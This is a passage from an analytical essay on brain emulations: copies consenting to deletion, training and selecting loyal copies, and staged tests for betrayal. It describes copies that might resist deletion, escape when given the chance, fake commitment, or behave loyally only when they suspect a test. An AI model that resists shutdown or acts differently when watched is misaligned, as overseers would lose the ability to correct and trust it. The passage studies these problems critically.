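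The comparison also persuades only those who already think that bodies do not matter. A drinker who forgets her evening has the same living brain in the morning. Someone who believes that a person is a living organism will say that the drinker survives for that reason, and that the spur has no body that continues in this way. Parfit would treat the two cases alike, because in both a stretch of experience has no successor while the experience before it does. He would not think it matters that the drinker keeps the same brain.

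The comparison between deletion and a forgotten evening depends most on there being a survivor who shares the copy's past up to a recent moment. On Parfit's view, the copy loses everything since the last state it shares with somebody who will go on living. After an hour, that is the contents of a lease and a passing mood, and the surviving Ruth would have read the lease in much the same way. After a month, it might include all the copy's work for a client and a quarrel with a colleague that has since been settled. After a year on shipping disputes, the copy may have friends who have never met the other Ruth and opinions that would surprise her. A year is only a fortieth of a forty-year-old's life, but it contains most of what she is currently trying to do.

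Parfit accepted that the length of the overlap between a person and a replica matters. He agreed that if an old man dies while a replica made forty years earlier lives on, this is much less good than ordinary survival, though better than ordinary death. If the replica had separated from him ten minutes or ten days before, Parfit thought, it would be about as good as ordinary survival. A year falls between these cases, and Parfit's theory sets no exact point at which deletion changes from forgetting to dying. A clan could set a limit by rule, but a copy's attitude toward deletion would presumably change gradually, and at different rates in different people.

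A clan could shorten the gap by saving the copy just before ending it. By Hanson's estimate, an emulation could afford an archive copy every five subjective minutes, so it would lose at most five minutes of memory. But the saved state helps only if someone will run it again. When a clan ends the Ruth who has come to loathe her client and starts Tuesday's Ruth in her place, it does not want the later Ruth back. Her file might sit in storage forever, and it is hard to see why that should comfort her. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, raise the same difficulty about backups in general, asking what rule would determine when to make one and what would stop somebody from eventually destroying it.

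### What people say about duplication

Nobody can yet ask an emulation whether it would accept deletion, so the nearest evidence is what philosophers, volunteers and people interested in brain preservation say about related cases.

In the PhilPapers surveys, professional philosophers judged whether a traveler survives or dies in a *teletransporter*, a machine that destroys the traveler's body and builds an identical one elsewhere from new matter. In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues surveyed biostasis practitioners, who work on preserving bodies and brains in the hope of later revival. The practitioners were asked whether a whole brain emulation, done as well as possible, would be a revival of themselves.

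| Who answered | Survival or revival | Death or no revival |
|---|---|---|
| 931 philosophers, 2009 | 38% | 31% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 35.2% | 40.1% |
| 22 biostasis practitioners, 2025 | 73% | 23% |

The remaining philosophers were undecided, thought there was no fact of the matter or gave some other answer. The two surveys had opposite results, but the later one approached a wider range of philosophers, so the difference need not mean that anyone changed their mind. Chalmers reports that answers in the 2009 survey depended heavily on the respondent's theory of identity. Among those who held a psychological theory, 67 percent thought the traveler survives and 22 percent thought the traveler dies. Among those who held a biological theory, 12 percent chose survival and 70 percent chose death.

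Shulman took the 2009 result as a sign that many people are willing to take a broad view of survival, but he also pointed out its main weakness, which is that the teletransporter gives the traveler a successor and involves no copy-sibling. A philosopher who answered "survival" has not said whether she would mind ending while another copy of her carried on. An answer of "death" doesn't rule out accepting deletion either, since Shulman's soldier would give that answer and go anyway.

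The practitioners are a small, self-selected group. McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 people, mostly through their own networks and a conference, and 22 replied. Of those, 13 mostly or fully expected an emulation to be a true revival, and 4 mostly or fully expected the opposite. An earlier survey of people interested in cryonics, which they cite, found that about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. Like the philosophers, these people answered a question about successors, but one practitioner made a remark that also applies to copies. He or she said that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would stay enthusiastic, while an emulation of someone with doubts would be distressed to find itself running on a computer, unless it had accepted the idea beforehand. If that is right, people who fear deletion before they are scanned will still fear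 it as copies.

In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* (2018), Sara Weaver and John Turri reported a series of studies in which people without philosophical training read stories about duplication and consistently judged that the same person existed in two places at once. Many philosophers had assumed that the ordinary idea of a person rules this out. The result suggests that people may accept the idea of one person in many copies more easily than the philosophical literature implies. But the participants had nothing at stake in judging a story, and someone could agree that both copies are the same person while thinking that the death of either is a tragedy.

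### Readiness to die for a group

The soldier's reason has been studied more than Parfit's because armies and revolutions already rely on it. William Swann, Ángel Gómez and their colleagues call the attitude behind it *identity fusion*. They measure it with pictures of a small circle for the self and a large circle for the group, drawn at varying distances. People count as fused if they pick the one with the small circle wholly inside the large one.

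*Dying and Killing for One's Group* (2010) reports experiments in which Spaniards responded to versions of the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone acts. Participants whose identity was fused with Spain were more ready than others to say that they would jump to their deaths in front of the trolley to save fellow Spaniards. They were also more ready to say this about saving other Europeans, but not Americans. In another experiment, fused participants endorsed pushing aside a fellow Spaniard who was about to jump, in order to jump themselves.

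People risk nothing by saying on a questionnaire that they would die for their group. *Brothers in Arms* (2014), by Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues, studied people who had taken real risks, 179 members of Libyan revolutionary battalions in 2011. When asked to choose the group with which they were most fused, front-line fighters were more likely than men in support roles to pick their battalion over their families. Men who were already more fused with their battalion may have been more likely to go to the front, or fighting together may have fused them.

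So people with the attitude Shulman needs do exist, and a clan of one person's copies might be an easy group to fuse with. But the Spaniards imagined saving several lives and the fighters hoped to bring down a government, while Ruth's copy would die to free an hour of server time. A soldier also accepts a risk of death and usually comes home, whereas the copy would certainly die. Swann and his colleagues also describe fused people as keeping a strong sense of their own individuality and caring about other members personally, not as interchangeable parts of the group. A Ruth who felt that way about the other Ruths might be ready to die for them, but she might also refuse to let the firm delete any of them.

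### Agreeing beforehand and agreeing at the end

Consent could come before the copying or just before the deletion. Ruth consents at nine o'clock, when she does not yet know which copy she will be. At 4:59 the copy decides whether to consent, knowing that she will be deleted.

As with the project that cost copy B money, the copy can regret Ruth's signature without any change in values. When Ruth signed at nine, she was choosing between a day with a spur and a day without one, and she had little to fear because her own continuer would be there in the evening. At 4:59 the copy is choosing between stopping and going on. Hanson predicted in a 1994 abstract that evolved values would lead most uploads to value life even when it is hard or short. Such an upload will readily agree to live for eight hours when the alternative is no life at all, but the same attachment to life is a reason to want a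 ninth hour once the eight are up.

Experience can also change a copy. Readers of Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias argued about copies that last two hours. One held that deleting such a copy is the same as perfectly erasing two hours of memory, which nobody would call murder. Another replied that two hours can transform a person, as when someone has a religious revelation and abandons his plans. He added that this copy spends its two hours dealing with an original who intends to destroy whatever is new in it, so it might come to see the original as an enemy. A third suggested asking the copy, which would take about ten seconds, and suspected that anyone unwilling to ask was afraid of hearing no. These comments come from unnamed readers and prove nothing about emulations, but asking the copy is the test that matters.

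If the copy refuses, the earlier signature gives the firm little justification for deleting her. If she is the same person as the Ruth who signed, she can change her mind, just as a patient who has signed a consent form can still refuse surgery. If she is a different person, she never signed anything. Parfit would say that it matters less than it seems which description is right, and that a copy made this morning has strong reasons to keep a promise Ruth made this morning. This argument is more convincing for a promise to work hard than for a promise to die. It also weakens the longer the copy lives, because she has fewer psychological connections to the Ruth who promised.

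A clan could make copies less resistant to ending their work by offering them retirement at a very low speed instead of deletion. Hanson calls slow retirement very cheap, and for a few copies it would be. He expects a typical working emulation to run at about a thousand times human speed, with costs roughly proportional to speed, so a retired copy running at human speed would cost a thousandth as much as a worker. But a clan that used one worker's slot to run spurs lasting one subjective hour each would produce about a thousand spurs every clock hour. If they all retired at human speed, their upkeep would equal the cost of the slot after one hour and 24 times that after a day.

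Keeping a year's retired spurs running at a millionth of human speed costs about 1 percent as much as the slot. At that speed, each spur would need 114 years to experience an hour. Hanson estimates from past eras that the age of emulations might last only a year or two before something else replaces it, and in two years a retired spur would experience about one minute. A copy that feared deletion might reasonably doubt that retirement was much better, unless it expected someone to speed it up again afterward.

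### When the consent is engineered

The remaining possibility is to make sure that copies accept deletion. A clan could look for people whose views already lead them to accept it, which a later section covers, or it could instill those views through training. Shulman expects some training of this kind, with educational experiments strengthening an emulation's willingness to sacrifice itself.

Bradley and Saad illustrate what such training might involve with a fictional emulation called Emma. In 2080 a company builds her from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is not a copy of any one person. The company tests her in staged situations that she believes are real, including fake escapes. When she makes an undesirable choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her parameters and tests her again. It puts her through stress and fear whenever she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops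 having them. By the end she holds her values deeply and they feel like her own. The company also rolls her back to her most productive states and divides its problems among short-lived copies of her. Bradley and Saad hold that this process destroys many Emmas, each a distinct person, and that destroying a person ordinarily wrongs them.

They then consider whether Emma's agreement could excuse this, and find several obstacles. The company can get her agreement only through a process that starts before she has agreed to anything. Consent should be informed, but the training depends on deceiving her. Treatment that would normally be a grave harm, and that doesn't benefit her, requires especially strong evidence of consent, much as a doctor needs stronger evidence from someone giving a kidney to a stranger than from someone having a routine operation. And because the training keeps changing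 her, her agreement at one point does not show that she would agree at another.

Some philosophers think a being could be designed so that sacrificing it would not wrong it. Bradley and Saad discuss a case from Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza called Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument built to want above all to plunge into the sun and send back what it learns. It knows its makers gave it this desire and is glad of it. Schwitzgebel and Garza still object that if the mission is trivial enough, Sun Probe lacks proper respect for itself and its makers did wrong to create it. By that standard, ending a copy to save an hour of server time is harder to justify than Sun Probe's mission. Another objection is that a being with such fixed desires has no real chance to reflect on its values and change them. Emma's case is worse than Sun Probe's, because her makers cannot choose her values from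 the start and must break down the ones she has.

A clan descended from Ruth would avoid some of these problems. She is an adult with a history of her own, and if she came to Parfit's view by reading Parfit, nobody engineered it. She could give informed consent before the scan. The problem of how to start does not arise for her. Her copies remember reaching those views and have the same reasons for them, so it seems fair to treat their consent as valid as hers at the moment they start.

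That advantage shrinks with every later intervention. If the firm trains Ruth's copies to be calmer about deletion and builds the next template from the calmest, it is doing a milder version of what the company did to Emma. Selection alone can have the same effect. Suppose the firm starts a thousand copies, asks each whether it accepts deletion, and deletes the forty that refuse. If it repeats this with each new template, it will end up with copies that nearly always say yes, without ever having changed a copy's mind directly. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that deletion is acceptable to someone free to refuse it, because the firm made no further copies of those that refused.

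The firm could avoid this by telling copies the truth about their situation, asking them again before deletion, and letting those who refuse keep running. It would then have to supply hardware for the copies that refused, an expense that a rival could avoid by training its copies not to refuse. A company might argue that if it held back, less scrupulous competitors would take the market and treat emulations worse. Bradley and Saad answer that this reasoning helps create a competitive race, because if every developer acted on it, each would have to worry about the others.

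## Choosing and testing the person to be copied

A clan that does not want to train its copies to accept deletion has to start from a person who already accepts it. It would have to distinguish that person from the many who do not and from some who pretend to.

### Who would volunteer

Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to use people at the peak of their careers, so the first volunteers would end their biological lives when they had a great deal to lose. He expects later scans to use young people, who are better able to learn. This order makes sense for buyers, who would at first want workers able to do the job immediately.

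In *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson concludes that the first people scanned must either regard emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or be scanned against their will. Agreeing to a destructive scan is therefore a partial test of a candidate. Hardly anyone would agree to it merely to impress an employer, and a person who thinks of her emulation as a stranger would refuse unless she was ready to die for the project.

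It could also attract the wrong people. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) ask in *Uploading Brain into Computer* whom to upload first, and name a form of immortality as the benefit for the volunteer. Someone who volunteers for that reason probably believes she will survive as software, which is one of the beliefs Shulman wants. But she also wants very much to go on living, and may object when she turns out to be the copy that ends at five o'clock.

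Feygin and colleagues would accept only informed volunteers between 21 and 65, taking the upper limit from the rules for pilots. They would exclude people with serious brain injuries, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violent crime. They would also bar the research staff and their close relatives, as the Human Genome Project barred laboratory staff from donating DNA, because colleagues might feel pressure to volunteer. The last rule is a drawback for a clan, since it excludes people who know most about emulation and may have thought hardest about whether they could live with it.

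### What the clan would look for

Shulman does not say how to weigh productivity, views about identity, and values against one another, and requiring all three greatly reduces the number of candidates. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is good enough at the work, 1 in 10 is at ease with being deleted, and 1 in 100 is devoted to a suitable cause. If these traits are unrelated, 1 person in 10 million has all of them, or about 800 people in a world of 8 billion.

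Competition might not allow so wide a search. Hanson told the journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that most emulations would descend from the few hundred humans who are most productive in the new economy. If 1 person in 1,000 has the commitment Shulman needs, and commitment is unrelated to productivity, the chance that at least one of the top 300 has it is about 26 percent. But commitment and productivity may be related. Hanson expects successful emulations to be religious, conscientious and agreeable more often than people are today, and such people might serve a common cause more readily than most. Accepting deletion, however, takes far more commitment than being a good colleague.

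Feygin and colleagues, by contrast, fear that the first emulation could become dangerous, so they look for compassion, a hopeful view of humanity and an aversion to conflict. They favor five values from a standard list of ten basic human values. Two are benevolence and concern for all people, and the others are achievement, stimulation and self-direction, which tend to go with satisfaction in life. They want someone less motivated by tradition and power. Such a person might make a safe first emulation but an awkward member of a superorganism, because she would keep judging for herself whether the cause still deserved her commitment.

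### Screening people before the scan

Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 is committed, meaning that she would accept deletion for the clan's cause. Suppose also that 90 percent of committed people pass a test for commitment, and only 1 percent of the rest do. Among 100,000 candidates, 100 are committed, and 90 of them pass. Of the other 99,900 candidates, 999 pass. Only about 8 percent of those who pass are committed, because uncommitted candidates far outnumber committed ones.

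A second test of the same quality would solve most of the problem if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. But the mistakes would probably be related, because some candidates pass by working out what the testers want. The last two rows of the table cover the case where 5 percent of uncommitted candidates can do this every time.

| Candidates who pass | Committed | Uncommitted | Share committed |
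|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Two tests with unrelated mistakes | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| One test, 5% of the uncommitted can fake | 90 | 5,944 | 1.5% |
| Two tests, 5% of the uncommitted can fake | 81 | 5,004 | 1.6% |

If some candidates are fakers, the second test removes nearly all the honest failures but none of the fakers. Employers have the same problem with integrity tests, which are questionnaires about honesty, past theft and attitudes to breaking rules. Many applicants can guess which answers the employer wants, so a high score may reflect honesty or a good guess. Someone who hoped to found a clan would have far more reason to work out the wanted answers than someone applying for a shop job.

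Feygin and colleagues try to get past such pretence by selecting in stages. Candidates first send a short application, then complete a deliberately tedious set of personality tests that puts off the half-hearted. The few who remain live with each other and the researchers for as long as the project can afford, so that the researchers can see how they normally behave. Pretending for months is harder than pretending for an afternoon. But the candidates would know that the researchers were watching, and nothing in a shared house resembles the choice a copy faces just before its deletion.

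The polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, shows how hard it is to screen for something rare. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical agency that tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumed a more accurate test than the research gave any reason to expect. If the examiners set the test to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail. If they set it so that only 39 loyal employees failed, 8 of the 10 spies would pass, even though the test would classify more than 99.5 percent of all employees correctly. The council judged the choice between failing so many loyal employees and missing so many spies unacceptable.

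Even the evidence for ordinary accuracy was poor. All 57 studies that the council used to estimate it concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, in which the liar knew exactly what he was lying about and had little to lose. Screening questions are vaguer, and screeners must predict applicants' future conduct from past conduct that may be quite different. Screening for commitment would depend even more on such predictions, since no candidate has ever faced deletion as a copy. The council also warned that people can deliberately alter the responses the polygraph measures, and that serious spies have the strongest incentive to learn how.

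A clan could improve its odds more easily by changing who takes the test. If 1 candidate in 10 were committed and there were no fakers, 91 percent of those who passed the same test would be committed. Recruiters might look in groups whose members have already taken risks for one another, such as the Libyan fighters whose identities had fused with their battalions. They could also accept people who will keep to the agreed terms of a limited life, as Hanson suggests, without requiring devotion.

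Doctors can use an imperfect screening test when they have a more accurate one for patients who fail it. The council found no such follow-up for the polygraph. Emulation would make a follow-up possible, because the testers could examine copies of anyone who passed. With the original figures and no fakers, a clan would have to test about 1,100 people to expect one committed person to pass, along with about 11 uncommitted people. As long as scanning destroys the brain, all twelve would have to lose their bodies before the more accurate test could begin.

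### Testing a saved state

Suppose the clan has scanned Ruth, the contract lawyer, and wants to know whether her copies will let the firm end them at five o'clock. A tester starts a copy from Tuesday's snapshot and gives it an ordinary day in a virtual office. At half past four the copy notices a connection to an outside server that someone left open. The tester records what the copy does, ends the run, and starts another copy from the same snapshot. This one gets an offer from a rival firm, or a message from another copy of Ruth suggesting they both escape.

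The second copy remembers nothing of the first test, so she cannot learn from it what the testers are looking for. A human candidate, by contrast, would become suspicious after two or three convenient chances to escape. The method also avoids two faults that the National Research Council found in polygraph studies. As far as the copy can tell, the stakes are real, whereas the subject of a mock-crime experiment knows they are not. The testers also see whether the copy escaped, while researchers who study real investigations often cannot independently confirm who lied.

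Shulman suggests observing the software directly. Testers could record the activity of every simulated neuron in copies that stayed and copies that fled, and look for signs that appear before the decision. The recordings' usefulness would depend on how well the testers understood them, and Hanson assumes that brains will still be poorly understood when emulations arrive. The council attributed part of the polygraph's trouble to a similar lack of understanding. Researchers had never developed and tested a theory of what produces the responses, so they could not tell whether results from one setting would hold in another.

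Staged tests can also put an upper limit on the chance of betrayal. Suppose 10,000 runs end without a betrayal, and let *p* be the chance of betrayal in each run. The chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^10,000, or approximately e^(−10,000*p*), which falls to 5 percent when 10,000*p* is about 3. The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that *p* is below about 3 in 10,000. If a million copies each met one such situation, there could still be 300 betrayals. To lower the limit to one in a million, the testers would need 3 million clean runs. If each run and each job lasted an hour, a million copies doing one job each would require three hours of testing per hour of work, although the clan could reduce this ratio by using the same snapshot for longer.

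The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but runs of copies can easily fail to be. Two copies started from one file and given identical inputs may do exactly the same thing, in which case 10,000 repetitions of one scene count as a single observation. If the testers run 100 trivial variations of each of 100 scenes, and a copy's choice depends almost entirely on the scene, they have only about 100 observations. The limit then rises to about 3 percent, or 30,000 betrayals among a million copies.

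The limit also applies only to situations like the ones the testers staged. A Ruth with the soldier's attitude could turn down any number of bribes and chances to escape, but still rebel if she saw evidence, genuine or forged, that the other Ruths had diverted the hospital's money. If the testers never staged that discovery, 10,000 clean runs would not show how she would react to it. An enemy who found the weakness could use it against every copy. A copy that passed the tests might also feel differently after some weeks of work.

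Copies might also guess that they are being tested. Hanson expects an emulation in an unusual situation to suspect that it is in a simulation and therefore to behave especially loyally. He also expects emulations to agree in advance to be placed occasionally in simulations that they can't distinguish from reality at the time. That agreement would answer part of Bradley and Saad's complaint about Emma, whose makers deceived her without asking.

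If a clan only wants good behavior, a copy's suspicion that she is being tested is useful. Let *q* be her estimate of the chance that the situation is staged, *G* what she would gain by betrayal if it is real, and *L* what she would lose if it is a test. A purely selfish copy betrays the clan only if (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qL*. If she thinks nine in ten such situations are staged, *G* must be more than nine times *L*. But a copy due for deletion at five has almost nothing of her own left to lose, so for *L* to matter to her, it must involve something beyond herself, such as whether anybody will start her snapshot again.

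The same suspicion is a problem for the testers, because a copy who behaves well for fear of a test gives little evidence of what she would do if she were sure nobody was watching. Repeated selection could make this worse. A clan that keeps choosing templates whose copies pass will select for people who are quick to recognize a test as well as for loyal people.

### Who decides

Feygin and colleagues want humanity to choose the first person together, and compare the choice to deciding what sort of god we would like to have. They reject a popular vote, and concede that a much less diverse group will probably do the work. They would prefer a candidate with experience in artificial intelligence research, and would rather upload a team of safety researchers together than a single person, to reduce the danger from one emulation that behaves badly. Shulman similarly hopes that shaping the characters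 of early emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation would keep later ones closer to human values.

The volunteer also has a say, but mostly before the scan, when she can still walk away and can demand terms about how many copies the firm makes and how it treats them. Afterward, her emulation runs on someone else's hardware, and Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, expects those who control the hardware to set the terms. According to Hanson, Caplan thinks most people would not regard emulations as human, so the law would not protect them. He expects humans, guided by self-interest, to control at first which brains they copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in.

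Hanson's reply about destructive scans is somewhat persuasive, since a person at the peak of her career is unlikely to volunteer for slavery. It would be less persuasive once scanning left the body unharmed, because a volunteer could then sell a scan of herself and go home, and only her copies would suffer if she had bargained badly.

### Whether employers would choose docile workers

If employers choose whom to copy, Caplan thinks they will want obedient people. In his review of *The Age of Em* on Econlib, he noted that Hanson predicts how emulations will live by analogy with ordinary people, but also expects all the copies to come from a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asked why that group would not consist of "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve their employers without complaint. In a later Econlib post (2016), he gave an economic reason for preferring docile workers,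 which is that their owners need not spend resources on frightening them. Slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers" to make them docile, and copying a docile person would achieve the same result faster.

Caplan thought that fear would also work. Hanson had cited research on motivation in which threats seem to help only with routine physical labor. Caplan replied in another Econlib post that this research concerns workers who are free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who were not, built a bomb quickly under threat of death. He added that owners would know unusually well what each copy could do, since most would descend from a few exceptional people. Owners could therefore set harsh quotas without constantly punishing workers who were already doing their best.

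If Caplan is right, copies would accept deletion, as Shulman expects, but they would do so to obey an owner and would share no goal of their own.

Hanson granted part of this in *Caplan on Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, writing that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and hardworking than people today. But he added that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we still understand them by analogy with ourselves. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he wrote that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. He found no claim that robot-like workers were the best at modern jobs in the dozens of articles on the correlates of productivity that he used for his book. When he asked Caplan for citations, Caplan referred him to the literature on the economics of slavery.

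Hanson explained why docility might be a handicap in *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who expected drugs and changes to the brain to leave emulations thinking only about the task in front of them. Hanson pointed out that breaks raise output in a way that seems to depend little on motivation. A wandering mind also finds problems and opportunities that nobody assigned, and workers who do only their immediate tasks often lose out to those who build relationships.

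Who is right probably depends on the job. One reader of Caplan's post had employed a man on work release from prison, who could not risk disagreeing with him, and said the man was more productive later as a free employee. Another reader suggested that coercion works where output is easy to measure, as in picking cotton, but not where the work takes creativity. These are only an anecdote and a guess, but for most skilled work they fit Hanson's case better than Caplan's. Caplan could answer that most emulations in Hanson's forecast are temporary copies doing short tasks. A copy that reviews one lease for an hour needs less initiative than the partner who runs the firm. An employer who could search among billions of people might also find a few who were both docile and brilliant.

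The best reply to Caplan on Shulman's behalf is that docility differs from loyalty. "My employer", like Ruth's "my client", can come to mean someone else. A thief who started a stolen copy would become its new employer, and the copy might serve him just as humbly. An owner of such workers would still need contracts, guards and courts, the expenses a superorganism is supposed to reduce. Testers could tell the two traits apart by staging an order from somebody with no right to give it, because a docile copy would tend to obey while a loyal one would ask whose interest the order served.

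### Whether devotion costs ability

Hanson objected on Overcoming Bias that Shulman's selection process would probably weaken other traits, such as mental agility, by pushing minds further toward total devotion. Genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into strongly loyal teams, he wrote, and people seem well adapted to them. He also doubts that the values in a large mind are easy to separate from its other parts. If they are not, it would be hard to strengthen Ruth's loyalty without disturbing the abilities that made her worth copying.

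The objection assumes that human loyalty evolved no further because more of it would have impaired thinking. But evolution would have stopped short of complete devotion even without that effect, because our ancestors' teammates were not copies of one another. A man who died for companients who lacked his disposition left fewer descendants, while they left more. When a copy in a clan sacrifices itself, others with the same disposition survive. The cells of a body are in a similar position, and many routinely die for the sake of the rest.

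Shulman could also avoid pushing anyone beyond the ordinary range by finding people who are already both able and devoted. Hanson's argument would then apply only to later training. But requiring commitment leaves fewer people to choose from. Suppose 100,000 people do a certain job, their output follows a normal distribution, and one standard deviation is worth 20 percent of the average. The best of them should be about 4.4 standard deviations above the average and produce 1.88 times as much. If 1 in 1,000 is committed, and commitment is unrelated to ability, the clan has 100 people to choose from. The best of those should be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average and produce 1.5 times as much.

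The clan's template would be about a fifth less productive than a rival's, before counting any loss of agility. To match the rival, its copies' willingness to be replaced would have to raise their output per hour of hardware by about 25 percent. If Hanson is right and committed people are also half a standard deviation less able on average, that figure rises to about a third. These figures depend on the assumed rarity of commitment and on how output is distributed at the extremes, but a clan could measure the effect of devotion itself. It could train a thousand copies from one snapshot toward greater devotion, leave another thousand as they were, and give both groups the same unfamiliar problems. The difference in their scores would be an estimate of how much the training had reduced agility.

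## Putting short-lived copies to work

If a committed template is less able than the best one a rival could find, the clan has to make up the difference by getting more work from each hour of hardware. Shulman and Hanson both expect large gains from short-lived copies. Shulman would start each copy from the emulation's most productive moment, while Hanson's copies start from an ordinary rested morning.

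### Starting every copy at its best

In Shulman's method, the clan saves an emulation regularly, finds out when it was most productive, and starts a new copy from that saved state for each short task, deleting the copy afterward. If a task needs more preparation than the peak would last, a copy first takes in the information, the clan saves that copy, and copies of the new snapshot each do a piece of the work.

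Suppose Ruth, the contract lawyer, works best at ten past nine on Tuesday morning, and a client sends 300 leases written under a statute she has never read. The clan runs one copy of her from that moment, and the copy spends two hours reading the statute. If the reading tires her, she can rest before the clan saves a new snapshot, so that all 300 copies made from it start rested. Each of them then reads one lease. Shulman lists boredom with repetitive work among the causes of poor performance, and this arrangement removes it because every copy is reading her first lease of the day.

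If the clan saved Ruth every five subjective minutes, as Hanson thinks it could afford to do, a twelve-hour working day would give it 144 snapshots to choose from. One hour of excellent work is weak evidence that Ruth was in an excellent state, because she may have had an easy lease. The clan could test each promising snapshot by starting a hundred copies from it, giving them all new leases, and comparing the averages. The best state for reading leases might also be a poor one for negotiating, so a clan would probably keep several.

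In Hanson's forecast, an emulation makes its short-lived copies, called spurs, at the start of its working day, and they end or retire that same day. He expects spurs to do most of the work in the emulation economy, and many of their tasks to take about one subjective hour. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says they last a few hours each. He estimates that using a spur cuts the cost of a task by a factor of two or three, but what the copy learned from the task is lost.

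### Where the saving comes from

An emulation of a human brain presumably needs sleep, because the software reproduces whatever makes the brain need it. Hanson expects emulations to work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day. A long-lived worker on that schedule uses two hours of running time for each hour of work, and one on an eight-hour day would use three. A spur uses only one, because it starts rested and ends before it needs to sleep. The twelve-hour and eight-hour schedules therefore give Hanson's factors of two and three.

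A Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em* illustrates the saving with a surgeon who performs five operations a day and needs to remember nothing from one day to the next. The surgeon sleeps for one full night, and the hospital then stores a copy. When a working copy begins to tire, it finishes its operation, the hospital deletes it, and a new copy of the rested surgeon starts the next operation, so no copy ever has to sleep again. Vacations work the same way. An emulation could spend every day on holiday while a thousand copies, made each morning, did the work, so more than 99.9 percent of the copies running at any time would be working.

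The review also suggests running a worker a thousand times faster during a week's vacation, so that it returns to work after a thousandth of a week. This shortens the employer's wait but barely lowers the cost, since a subjective week costs about the same at any speed. The employer saves money by resting one copy on behalf of many.

Unlike a long-lived worker, a spur has to be briefed on its task and report what it found. Let *t* be the length of the task, *o* the time spent on briefing and reporting, and *f* the share of a long-lived worker's running time that it spends working. The spur's advantage is then *t* / (*f* × (*t* + *o*)), which is the worker's running time divided by the spur's. For a one-hour task with 20 minutes of briefing and 10 of reporting, the spur runs for 90 minutes and a worker on a twelve-hour day runs for 120, so the advantage falls from 2 to 1.33.

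| Briefing and reporting for a one-hour task | Spur's running time | Advantage over a 12-hour worker | Advantage over an 8-hour worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 minutes | 70 minutes | 1.71 | 2.57 |
| 30 minutes | 90 minutes | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 60 minutes | 120 minutes | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 120 minutes | 180 minutes | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The table assumes that the spur reads its instructions alone. If a long-lived colleague who works twelve hours a day spends 20 minutes explaining the job, that uses 40 minutes of running time on top of the spur's 20, which cancels the whole advantage even before the spur reports back. A briefing therefore takes the least running time when the copy already remembers it. If Ruth reads the client's file herself and then makes her spurs, they already know what she wants and why. The two hours she spent on the statute, divided among her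 300 copies, come to 24 seconds each.

### Which jobs suit spurs

The surgeon's job suits spurs because each operation is complete in itself. Reviewing leases suits them too, if a copy can sum up what it found in a paragraph. In general, the work should take much longer to do than to describe, and the result should be quick to check. A spur that spends an hour finding a faulty line in a program can report it in a few seconds, and anyone can test whether changing that line fixes the fault.

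Spurs are less useful for a two-year lawsuit. What Ruth learns from one witness changes the questions she asks the next, and opposing counsel behaves differently toward someone who remembers last month's broken promise. Managing people has the same difficulty. If a spur hears an employee's complaint and ends at five o'clock, whoever has the next conversation must rely on its notes, which will leave out most of what the spur noticed.

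Some of this difficulty goes away if the clan and its partners copy groups. Hanson expects employers to create whole teams together, and spurs to deal more with one another than with long-lived emulations. A hospital could save a surgeon, an anesthetist and two nurses at eight in the morning, when all four were rested and had just agreed on a plan, and start a new copy of the team for each patient. The team members would already know one another and how each likes to work.

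A reader commenting under *Video Robin Hanson Uploads Economics 101* argued, more radically, that an employer who can create and delete workers every ten minutes does not need an organization at all. Each worker would get its job when it started and return the result to whoever needed it, as the parts of a computer program do. Any work that could be divided would be finished immediately, leaving only work that must be done in sequence. The reader may be right about a stock of 300 leases, but somebody still has to decide how to divide the work, which is a large part of most skilled jobs. Hanson expects some very fast individuals or small teams to spend their whole subjective lives building a single software system, and they would gain nothing from being replaced every hour.

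### How much performance varies

Hanson bases his case for hour-long tasks on fatigue research. In a passage of *The Age of Em* quoted by Slate Star Codex, he writes that mental performance falls by about 0.1 percent per minute of work and recovers by about 1 percent per minute of rest. People therefore need to spend about a tenth of the working day on breaks, taken no more than an hour or two apart.

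These rates imply a small gain from freshness alone. A copy that starts at its peak and works for an hour without a break finishes 6 percent below its starting level, so it averages 97 percent of its peak. A worker who takes regular short breaks works about ten minutes of every eleven, so even at a constant peak it averages about 91 percent. The copy's advantage is about 7 percent. Nearly all of the factor of two or three comes from skipping sleep and leisure.

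At the same rates, hour-long spurs are less efficient when the work is one long job. Suppose each spur needs 30 minutes of briefing and reporting. A series of one-hour spurs would produce about 65 percent of peak output per hour of running time. One spur that was briefed once, worked a twelve-hour day with breaks and reported at the end would produce about 87 percent. The one-hour spurs are more productive only if briefing and reporting take less than about four minutes. They remain a good choice for separate tasks that each need their own briefing anyway. The next section adds to this comparison what a copy learns during the day and how its values might drift.

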